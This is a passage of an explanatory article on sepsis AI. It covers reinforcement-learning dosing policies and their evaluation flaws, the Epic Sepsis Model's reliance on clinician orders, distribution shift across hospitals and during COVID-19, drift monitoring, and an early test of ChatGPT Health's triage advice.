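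On the records from the other intensive care units, the AI Clinician had an estimated value of 84.5 and the clinicians 56.9. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough formula for converting these values into death rates. With 14 steps and a discount of 0.99, the clinicians' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to between 1% and 2%. No choice of fluid and vasopressor doses could plausibly prevent nine in ten sepsis deaths in intensive care, so most of the apparent gain is probably an artefact of the method.

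### What critics found and how the developers answered

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, ran similar experiments on sepsis patients from the same Boston database. Their learned policies tended to give minimal treatment to the sickest patients, which makes no clinical sense. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the software rated aggressive treatment as bad and minimal treatment, which it had few examples of, as possibly better. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes the same failure, in which common treatments for very ill patients have low values and rare ones have high but noisy values.

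They also tested how much a policy depends on arbitrary choices. They sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the sorting four times with different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. If no clinician reviews the recommendations, a random number chosen during development could decide a patient's dose.

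Off-policy evaluation did not reliably expose bad policies either. Gottesman and colleagues used it to score a learned policy, the clinicians' own, a random policy and one that never treated anybody. The estimates had similar medians and spreads too wide to support firm conclusions. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains how a policy of withholding treatment from all critically ill patients could score well. Clinicians almost never withhold treatment from these patients, so those who died get weights close to zero and barely affect the average.

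Jeter, Josef and colleagues made a related criticism of the AI Clinician in 2019. They noted that a policy of giving no drugs outscored the clinicians in most runs. They also objected to the four-hour steps and to vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure.

The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied in the same year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the no-drug policy scored well because the method counted only the healthiest patients. They denied that this explained their own result, because a system biased towards untreated patients would mostly have recommended no treatment, and theirs recommended more vasopressor. This argument rules out the crudest form of the bias, but not a milder one in which the patients whose treatment happened to match a low-dose vasopressor policy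 were healthier than the variables showed.

They also argued that the software avoided exotic treatments, because more than 5% of past decisions matched the recommended dose in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, clinicians chose the recommended dose 5% of the time or less. Their case for rewarding survival rather than normal blood pressure is stronger. Trials have found no difference in deaths between different pressure targets in sepsis, and pushing a measurement towards normal can harm patients in the long run. They accepted that four-hour intervals between decisions were coarse, but such intervals are disqualifying for emergency care, since noradrenaline acts within minutes and a median visit at Stanford would contain only one decision.

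The 2018 paper also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the system's advice. The developers later pointed out that this comparison was flawed because it used each patient's average dose. A patient who got a litre too much fluid and then a litre too little counted as a perfect match. The developers described the system as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

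### Teaching the software to avoid dangerous doses

In later work, the developers tried to build safety limits into the training. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazardous decisions:

- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure
- giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure
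- giving no fluid when both blood pressure and the pressure in the large veins are low
- giving the maximum fluid dose to a patient who has normal blood pressure and is already overloaded with fluid

Researchers retrained the AI Clinician with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision in the records. Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original software recommended 20,079, and the retrained version recommended 18,929. The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90, partly because the new score included the penalties.

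The 12% reduction compared with clinicians is real but small, partly because of the size of the penalty. If the software still gained 100 points for survival and lost 100 for death, each percentage point of survival was worth two points. It would then accept a hazardous decision whenever it estimated a survival gain of more than 15 percentage points, and critics distrust such estimates. A fixed rule outside the model that forbade the four combinations would bring the count to zero, although the rule would still have to specify a dose for an untreated patient.

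Some of the clinicians' "hazardous" decisions were probably right. Clinicians left more than half of the very low blood pressures untreated, mostly in patients who were otherwise less ill. Festor and colleagues suggest that the clinicians chose to tolerate the low pressure in these cases. A clinician at the bedside can make that exception for an individual patient.

### Vasopressin and other work since 2025

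The most prominent successor covers a narrower decision. Patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure stays dangerously low despite fluids, usually get noradrenaline first, and doctors disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data from 3,608 patients in California to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They rewarded the model for survival and for improvements in blood pressure, organ function, noradrenaline dose and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

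They tested the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. The model would have started vasopressin in 87% of them, whereas clinicians started it in 31%. After adjustment for measured differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

The evidence for the vasopressin rule is better than the evidence for the AI Clinician. Both teams compared deaths using records from other hospitals, but the AI Clinician's developers used four-hour steps and did not adjust the death rates for how ill the patients were. The vasopressin team used one-hour steps and made that adjustment. To check for a spurious effect, they also tested whether following the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours, and found no association.

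But the result is fragile. It lost statistical significance when the team used two-hour steps or gave the components of the reward equal weight. They calculated that a hidden factor could explain the whole association if it was linked to both treatment and death by a ratio of 1.46. For comparison, severity in the invented example above made treatment four times as likely and death at least five times as likely. The model already accounts for measured severity, so a hidden factor would need to have an effect beyond that. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon surgeons dealt with it, and either could plausibly be strong enough to explain the association.

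Clinicians' timing also rarely matched the rule's. Among 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians gave it, only 14% started in the recommended hour. Three simple rules, such as starting when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, had worse estimated results than usual care. Either those rules are worse, or differences in how sick patients were still distorted the comparison.

*OVISS*, The Bottom Line's critical appraisal of the study, found problems in the design. The training method could choose, without penalty, actions that no clinician had taken in a given state. The reward subtracted 20 points for a death and added one for each hour survived, so a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours scored the same as one who died there after 44. The 87% may also be due to the model having only one drug to offer. When Gottesman and colleagues gave a model control of intubation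 alone, it intubated far too readily because it identified patients who needed more care and had no other way to provide it. The excess disappeared once the model could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, intensive care physician Natalie Achamallah said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. A Cleveland Clinic pilot, listed in DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, is designed to randomise 300 patients to early or standard vasopressin. It was still recruiting in March 2026, and it tests early treatment based on the noradrenaline dose rather than on the learned rule.

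Newer methods try to keep recommendations close to what the records can support. According to *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a system that imitates clinicians stays near the evidence but ignores whether patients lived, while one that pursues the best estimated outcome tends towards treatments that the records cannot verify. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, used a method that gives lower scores to rarely seen actions, but its 24-hour steps are too long to be useful in an emergency. *medR* (2026) shortens the steps to one hour and keeps the 25 dose combinations. It also excludes hospital stays of less than 24 hours, and therefore anyone who died on the first day.

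*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) generates synthetic records to fill in treatments that clinicians seldom gave. These records can make training more stable, but they cannot show how real patients would respond, because the program that generates them learned from the same few cases.

All these systems share a weakness in how they are evaluated. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) warned that later methods still relied on off-policy evaluation, so reliable benchmarks were still lacking. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) proposes reporting a range instead of a single score where the records do not support an action, and cautions that benchmark results "are not clinical evidence". The PRECISE trial, described in *Development to implementation to evaluation*, takes a slower but more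 convincing approach. An algorithm identifies a type of sepsis patient who may do better on one kind of fluid, and the trial randomly assigns whether the clinician gets an alert suggesting it. The trial covers only one choice between two common fluids, so testing 25 dose combinations this way would probably take much longer.

### Models that learn what clinicians suspect

Prediction models can also depend on clinicians' decisions, which matters once the models' output triggers treatment. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so an order is good evidence of sepsis, but the model receives that evidence only after a clinician has already considered the diagnosis.

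The definition of sepsis used in training had the same flaw. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan told Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. A stricter clinical definition does not fix the timing. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patients met the standard definition.

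Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the first version depended on clinicians. They took its scores from 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and progressively removed the later scores. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician had acted.

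| Scores included | AUROC | Cases flagged (sensitivity) | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that a clinician had acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The last column shows the same thing, because choosing patients at random would also have been right about 5% of the time. Removing only the scores after a blood culture order lowered the AUROC to 0.53, the largest drop for any single type of order. Clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria in 85% of sepsis cases, so the model's usual test consisted largely of patients they were already investigating or treating.

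The Epic model's reliance on clinicians' orders explains only part of its 0.15 drop in AUROC. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used no orders, only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This suggests that roughly 0.09 of the Epic model's drop came from the lack of information in early records and the other 0.06 from its reliance on orders. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, therefore goes too far in concluding that the model "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology". The test may also understate any model's performance, because it used each patient's highest score, and patients who never raised suspicion kept collecting scores until discharge, which gave them more chances of a high one.

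Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations, using the model in different workflows, had published on how it helped patients. A model can help even if it mostly repeats clinicians' suspicions, for example by reminding a busy team about a patient whose blood culture somebody ordered two hours ago. Version 2 also seems to repeat those suspicions less, since its alerts came hours before the first orders in the cases it caught.

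### What disappears along with the clinician

That kind of reminder works only while clinicians still look for sepsis themselves. Suppose a hospital let version 1 start antibiotics on its own, and staff came to rely on it and stopped looking. They would order fewer blood cultures and lactate tests, the corresponding fields would stay empty, and the scores would stay low. An empty field, which used to mean that a clinician had seen the patient and was not worried, would now mean that nobody had checked for sepsis.

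Such a system could catch more than the 20% of cases shown in the table, because untreated patients get worse and their vital signs would eventually push the score over the alert threshold. But those alerts would come later, and the reason for automating was to treat patients earlier. The opposite error is also possible if the software counts its own antibiotic order as an input, because an order triggered by a false alarm then raises the patient's next score, which makes the alarm look correct.

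Treatment policies also depend on clinicians in a less obvious way. In the AI Clinician's records, nurses and doctors watched the patient throughout each four-hour step and turned the vasopressor down if blood pressure rose too far. The software treats the outcome as the result of the dose, although those corrections also affected it. A pump that held the same dose for four hours with nobody watching would deliver a different treatment, and the records don't show how patients fare on it.

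A silent trial would miss this problem because clinicians keep ordering tests and adjusting doses while the software runs unseen, so it has every input it learned to use and looks as accurate as before. A better test is to hide all clinician orders from the software and measure its accuracy. Developers can also restrict the inputs to measurements that staff take from every patient. The PRECISE algorithm, for example, uses only temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure. For early sepsis, though, the 0.51 that Kamran and colleagues got from a model without orders suggests that routine data may not be enough. If so, a hospital that wanted to remove the clinician would have to replace the missing information, for instance by testing lactate in every emergency patient, and retrain the model on the results.

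## When patients or hospitals differ from the training data

Even a model that uses only routine measurements can fail when new patients differ from those in its training records. This is a form of distribution shift, which is any difference in patients, practices or data between a model's training and its use. An experienced nurse will often notice that this winter's patients are unlike last winter's, but software keeps applying the patterns it learned unless somebody has built in a check for such changes.

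### Three kinds of distribution shift

In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, but patients with the same signs still have the same risk. For example, an emergency department that starts taking residents from more nursing homes will see more frail people in their nineties, and a model trained on few such patients has little basis for estimating their risk.

In label shift, a disease becomes rarer or more common, but patients who have it look the same as before. During a meningitis outbreak, for instance, a teenager with a fever and a stiff neck is more likely than usual to have meningitis.

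Concept drift is a change in the link between signs and disease. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, give the example of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Older blood tests for it were positive almost only in heart attacks, while newer, more sensitive tests can be positive in various conditions. A model trained on the old test could recommend heart attack treatment for someone whose troponin is raised for another reason.

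Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) caution in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* that real medical data may not fit any one of these categories and that several changes can happen at once. A new hospital also brings infrastructure shift because it delivers its data differently.

A change in the rate of disease is the easiest to calculate. With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and a share p of patients who have the disease, the positive predictive value is

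Se × p / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

At Michigan's 60% sensitivity and 83% specificity, 13% of alerts are correct when 4.1% of patients have sepsis, but only 3% are correct when 1% do, as calculated earlier. The number of alerts falls only from 188 to 174 per 1,000 patients, so staff would have little sign that each alert had become about a quarter as likely to be right. For treating every alert to do more good than harm, the average benefit to a patient with sepsis would have to be more than 28 times the average harm to a patient without it, up from six and a half times. Specificity would have to rise to 96% for 13% of alerts to be correct at the 1% sepsis rate.

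### Version 2 of the Epic model in four health systems

Specificity also varies between hospitals. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Each health system had already adjusted the model using its own past patients, so the differences below remained after local training. For each system, the researchers found the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

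| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
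| Alerts per case in the whole stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Sepsis encounters excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The alerts-per-case rows include every score above the threshold, and the model recalculates every 15 minutes, so one patient can account for dozens of alerts. For sepsis within the next four hours, alerts per case ranged from 24 to 69. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cut the total considerably, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

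Version 2 was better than version 1 at every site. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%.

MetroHealth had less than half Michigan's rate of sepsis but a higher positive predictive value, the reverse of what the formula predicts when specificity stays fixed. This is probably because its patients without sepsis were healthier, with a median stay of 0.2 days compared with 0.7 at Michigan, and a model can easily distinguish minor conditions such as a sprained ankle from sepsis. Malcom describes a similar pattern for version 1 across nine hospitals in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

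A high AUROC can therefore depend as much on a hospital's patients as on its software. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a test of version 2 at the Massachusetts hospital group Mass General Brigham, found an AUROC of 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. More than two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and these mostly low-risk patients raised the overall figure. For software that starts treatment, 0.75 is the more useful number, because the hard decisions concern patients who are clearly ill but whose illness is uncertain.

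Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no complete blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share of sepsis cases caught at the table's thresholds from 60% to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Staff probably suspected sepsis in many of the excluded patients, but software acting alone would have had no reliable score for some of the patients who arrived sickest.

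### Why hospitals cannot copy a threshold

Michigan already misses 40% of sepsis cases at its threshold of 14, and it would miss more at Emory's threshold of 37. Emory would catch more sepsis if it lowered its threshold to 14, but it would also treat many more people who did not have it. The scores are not probabilities (a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk), and the same score can correspond to different risks at different hospitals because each hospital trains its own copy of the model.

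One threshold may not suit all patients, even within a single hospital group. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9 for all encounters and 18 for patients admitted from the emergency department. At 18, the model caught 69% of sepsis cases among those admitted patients, but it flagged 36% of them, and only about one in five flagged patients had sepsis. The alert rate can also change over time. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% of later scores.

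The link between clinical signs and disease can also vary within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95.1% of the clinical variables studied at one hospital were significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Part of that gap may come from differences in patient numbers between services, since smaller samples produce fewer significant results. Lactate was the only variable associated with sepsis in all nine services.

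The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alert. A hospital that sends a nurse to check the patient can accept many false alarms, whereas one that starts antibiotics automatically needs a higher threshold, so it will miss more sepsis.

### When the definition of sepsis changes

The Mass General Brigham study tested version 2 against three definitions of sepsis in the same 198,494 encounters. The positive predictive values below come from thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

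| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

If a hospital changed its definition of sepsis from Sepsis-3 to SEP-1, the software's AUROC would improve and its positive predictive value would fall by two fifths, even though the patients were the same. The definition does not affect which patients need antibiotics, so the change would at first distort only the measurement of the software's performance. Patients would be at risk later if the hospital retrained the software on the new definition and it started withholding treatment from people it used to treat.

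Billing rules can have a similar effect. Finlayson and colleagues cite research showing that hospitals recorded 2.8 times as much severe sepsis almost immediately after new US payment codes for sepsis took effect. Recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell, as one would expect if hospitals had begun to include milder cases.

### Sepsis Watch moves from Duke to Ohio

Some models transfer well without retraining. Duke University trained Sepsis Watch on patients from 2014 and 2015 and has used it in routine care since 2018. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, ran it on 205,005 past encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Two of the departments were not attached to a hospital. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

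An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives the results by site. When each department's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 16% and 24% of alerts were correct. When the researchers set the thresholds so that 20% of alerts were correct, the model caught 76% of cases at the largest department and 27% at one of the standalone departments. So the model could still rank patients at Summa, but the hospital system would have needed its own outcome data to choose thresholds.

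The test was also fairly lenient. It excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and defined sepsis partly by vital signs and laboratory values that the model also uses as inputs. The data come from 2020 and 2021, but the researchers did not examine how accuracy changed during COVID-19 waves.

### Sepsis alerts as COVID-19 arrived

Ordinary drift in patient data is slow, so a hospital has years to notice the decline in a model's performance. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes an intensive care sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms.

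In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic sepsis model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case, allowing one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before | Two weeks after | Three weeks after | Five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,861 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,042 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
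| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 15% | 21% | 23% |

The University of Michigan switched off its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported that the volume of alerts "felt untenable", according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

Nobody measured whether the extra alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that explains only part of the rise. If none of the 3,525 missing patients had ever set off an alert, the share of patients with alerts would have risen from 9% to 14% instead of the actual 21%, and the daily number of alerts would have stayed at 953. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from existing patients who got worse.

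*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the letter that Finlayson's supplement accompanies, describes the Michigan alerts as spurious and says that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. In a hypothetical example, 40 of every 100 patients with fever and fast breathing used to have bacterial sepsis. Then 200 COVID-19 patients with the same signs arrive alongside the usual 100, and 10 of the 200 also have bacterial sepsis. The risk for patients with those signs is now 50 in 300, or about 17%, but the model still estimates it at 40%.

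A correct sepsis alert could also lead to the wrong treatment. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found that at five Massachusetts hospitals, 28.2% of stays with a positive test for the virus involved sepsis caused by it. Software that automatically ordered the standard sepsis treatment would have given these patients antibiotics, which do not act on a virus, even if its alerts had a perfect AUROC.

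*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), a study led by the software company Dedalus, tested sepsis models on past records from two German hospitals and found neither a jump in alerts nor a significant loss of AUROC during the pandemic. The developers had trained separate models for each hospital and removed inputs that merely reflected a clinician's suspicion, and either step may have helped. The models' predicted risks still drifted away from the observed rates.

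### Mass-casualty conditions

An explosion or a train crash can change an emergency department's mix of patients within an hour, causing all three kinds of shift at once. The patients are younger and injured, few have sepsis, and the same signs have different causes. A fast heartbeat and low blood pressure usually result from bleeding, and injury can raise the white cell count even without infection.

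In a department with 40 patients, two of whom have sepsis, the software would produce about one correct alert and six false ones at Michigan's sensitivity and specificity. If 60 injured people then arrived, none with sepsis, and the software flagged half of them, there would be about 36 false alerts and still only one correct one. Automatic sepsis treatment would be dangerous for many of the injured, because large volumes of intravenous fluid dilute the blood's clotting factors, and a drug that raises blood pressure can hide continuing blood loss.

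Missing data would make the scores less reliable. An overloaded laboratory returns blood counts late, and version 2 of the Epic model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count. Treatment software was also trained on data from hospitals with enough beds, pumps and blood. When those run short, the software may recommend the last pump for a patient who would benefit from it, even though another patient needs it more.

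The 2021 letter recommends temporarily switching a model off or retraining it after such "black swan" events. A hospital can't retrain a model during an emergency such as a train crash, so it could instead decide in advance to turn off automatic treatment whenever it declares a major incident. This would take one phone call and no statistical analysis, but the hospital would lose the software's help when it has the fewest staff to spare.

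### Detecting drift without knowing outcomes

It is hard to monitor a model by comparing its predictions with what happened, because outcomes arrive late and somebody often has to read charts to establish them. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a monitoring method that doesn't need outcomes. They used records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death within two weeks. They trained the model on data up to 2018 and simulated its use in 2019 and 2020.

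The method first runs the model on a reference group of earlier patients and on a group of recent ones. It keeps only the model's outputs, which reduces 91 inputs per patient to a predicted risk. It then measures how far apart the two groups of outputs are, using a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy:

D² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are outputs for two earlier patients, b and b′ are outputs for two recent ones, and k is close to 1 when two outputs are similar and close to 0 when they are not. For a simple example, let k be 1 if both patients are low-risk or both are high-risk, and 0 otherwise. If 10% of earlier patients and 30% of recent ones are high-risk, k averages 0.82 for two earlier patients, 0.58 for two recent ones and 0.66 for one of each, so D² is 0.08. D² would be zero if both groups had the same share of high-risk patients.

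Next, a statistical test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a distance that large. The researchers repeated the comparison every day on the most recent 14 days of patients. A low enough probability triggered an update of the model.

The detector picked up differences between types of hospital and changes in how often one hospital ordered two common blood tests. Those changes in ordering lowered the AUROC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The detector found no overall shift for the pandemic, but found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

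The method detected nothing when two hospitals adopted the more sensitive troponin test. That change may have been harmless for this model, but the method would also miss some harmful changes. If the same signs start to indicate a different disease while the mix of signs stays the same, the model's outputs don't change, so comparing inputs or outputs can't reveal the problem. Detecting it requires finding out what disease the patients actually had.

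Subasri and colleagues report that updating the model after detected shifts raised its AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with not updating it. Since a perfect AUROC is 1, the model without updates could have scored at most 0.56, yet they also report values of 0.75 to 0.87 for several disease groups in test data from the same two years. It is plausible that updating helped, but hard to believe that it helped this much.

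### Why a fast crisis outruns the detector

The Toronto method worked best with 1,000 encounters per test, and *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* likewise found that detection depends heavily on sample size. At the rates in the four-system validation, Michigan would need about four days to collect 1,000 encounters and Oregon about 15. Detecting a large shift takes fewer patients, but a 14-day window dilutes the shift, because three days into a crisis roughly four fifths of the window still predates it. The 60 casualties of a train crash would make up less than 2% of two weeks' patients at Michigan.

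Updating the model takes even longer. The best results in Toronto came from updates every 120 days using the previous 60 days of data, partly because outcomes take time to appear in the record. By then the first wave of an epidemic may be over, and a model retrained on it may be wrong for the next patients. Zhou and colleagues found that training on all past data was often best, although using only recent data worked better for some datasets. A hospital cannot easily tell during a crisis which approach suits its own data.

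A cruder form of monitoring, a daily chart of the share of patients with a sepsis alert, could have given an earlier warning in 2020. That share stayed between 9% and 10% in the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 cases and was 15% two weeks after them, although the number of alerts per day had risen by only 9%. The chart would have shown the change a week or more before Michigan switched its alerts off. It would not have shown whether the alerts were wrong, but an unexplained jump is reason enough to restore clinician review when software treats patients automatically.

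Michigan acted because nurses, who had to answer every alert, complained about the surge. If the software had been ordering antibiotics by itself, the first sign of trouble might have been a shortage in the pharmacy. A hospital that removes clinician review therefore needs better monitoring than one that keeps it, but according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, few recent reports describe monitoring systems in use. Statistical safeguards such as conformal prediction, which sets limits on a model's error rate, don't replace this monitoring, because in their standard form they also assume that new patients resemble earlier ones.

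### How a deployed system changes its own records

Once software influences treatment, it also affects the records that hospitals use to test it. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, and the patient's organ function worsened. An alert makes clinicians more likely to order cultures and antibiotics, so some patients whose organs are failing for another reason will meet the definition because of the alert.

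In the Michigan example of 1,000 patients, the software raised 25 correct alerts and 163 false ones. Suppose 10 of the false alerts are for patients whose kidney function is worsening from dehydration, and each alert prompts a clinician to order cultures and antibiotics. The records now count those 10 alerts as correct, making 35 out of 188, so the positive predictive value rises from 13% to 19%. Sensitivity rises from 60% to 69%, because the software appears to have caught 35 of 51 cases. Both figures rise even though the software has not improved, and ten patients have received antibiotics they didn't need.

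Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their 2026 results, but they note that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when version 2 replaced version 1. That is only partly reassuring, because version 1 also sent alerts, so the earlier rate may already have been too high. Mass General Brigham provides better evidence, because it ran version 2 without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC there was 0.89, and the positive predictive value was 20% at 60% sensitivity, both within the range of the four health systems. This suggests that any inflation was probably modest.

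Successful treatment distorts the records in the opposite direction. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient's organs never fail, the record shows an alert without sepsis. Retraining on such cases weakens the model's link between those early signs and sepsis, so it may stop flagging patients like those it helped most. The developers of Sepsis Watch warn in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that retraining will have to account for patients who never developed sepsis after the software prompted clinicians to treat them.

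Automatic treatment would make both distortions worse. A clinician who reviews alerts rejects some of them, and those patients show what happens without treatment. If software orders a culture and antibiotics after every alert, every flagged patient automatically meets the infection half of the definition, and none goes untreated. Researchers then can't tell from the records whether the alerts were right or the treatment helped.

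A hospital can reduce the problem by marking every order the software triggered and having specialists judge a sample of cases without seeing the score. It could also send a random share of alerts to a clinician instead of treating those patients automatically. This would keep some independent decisions in the records without denying anyone care, as long as the clinician is available quickly enough.

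## Emergency advice from language models

A language model such as ChatGPT takes free text, such as a patient's description of chest pain or a doctor's notes, and writes an answer that may name a diagnosis, a drug or how soon to seek care. It has no equivalent of the alert threshold that a hospital can raise when it gets too many false sepsis alerts. Developers can instruct the model to be more cautious, but they have to test it again to find out how many more emergencies it catches and how many false alarms it adds.

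Unlike a sepsis score, a language model's advice comes with a fluent explanation, which may help a clinician spot a mistake or may make bad advice more convincing. The advice can change when somebody describes the same patient in different words. It can change even when the description is identical, because most models choose each word partly at random.

A doctor who asks a model about a patient can check the answer against the patient's condition, but someone at home who asks whether to go to hospital gets advice that no clinician reviews. The person at home also has to decide which symptoms to mention. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its health tool for the public, in January 2026. Within weeks it reported that about 40 million people were using the tool daily, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for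 sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) describes a later feature that lets people share their records with the chatbot. With those records, the model could take into account a blood thinner that the user forgot to mention, if the medication list is up to date.

### The ChatGPT Health test

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. Three physicians decided how urgently each of the 60 cases needed care. The researchers then entered each case in 16 variations, which produced 960 responses. The variations changed the patient's race and sex, added obstacles such as lack of insurance, and added a friend's or relative's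 opinion of the symptoms.

For half of the cases, the physicians accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency. The other 30 had a single correct answer.

| Correct advice | Cases | Responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

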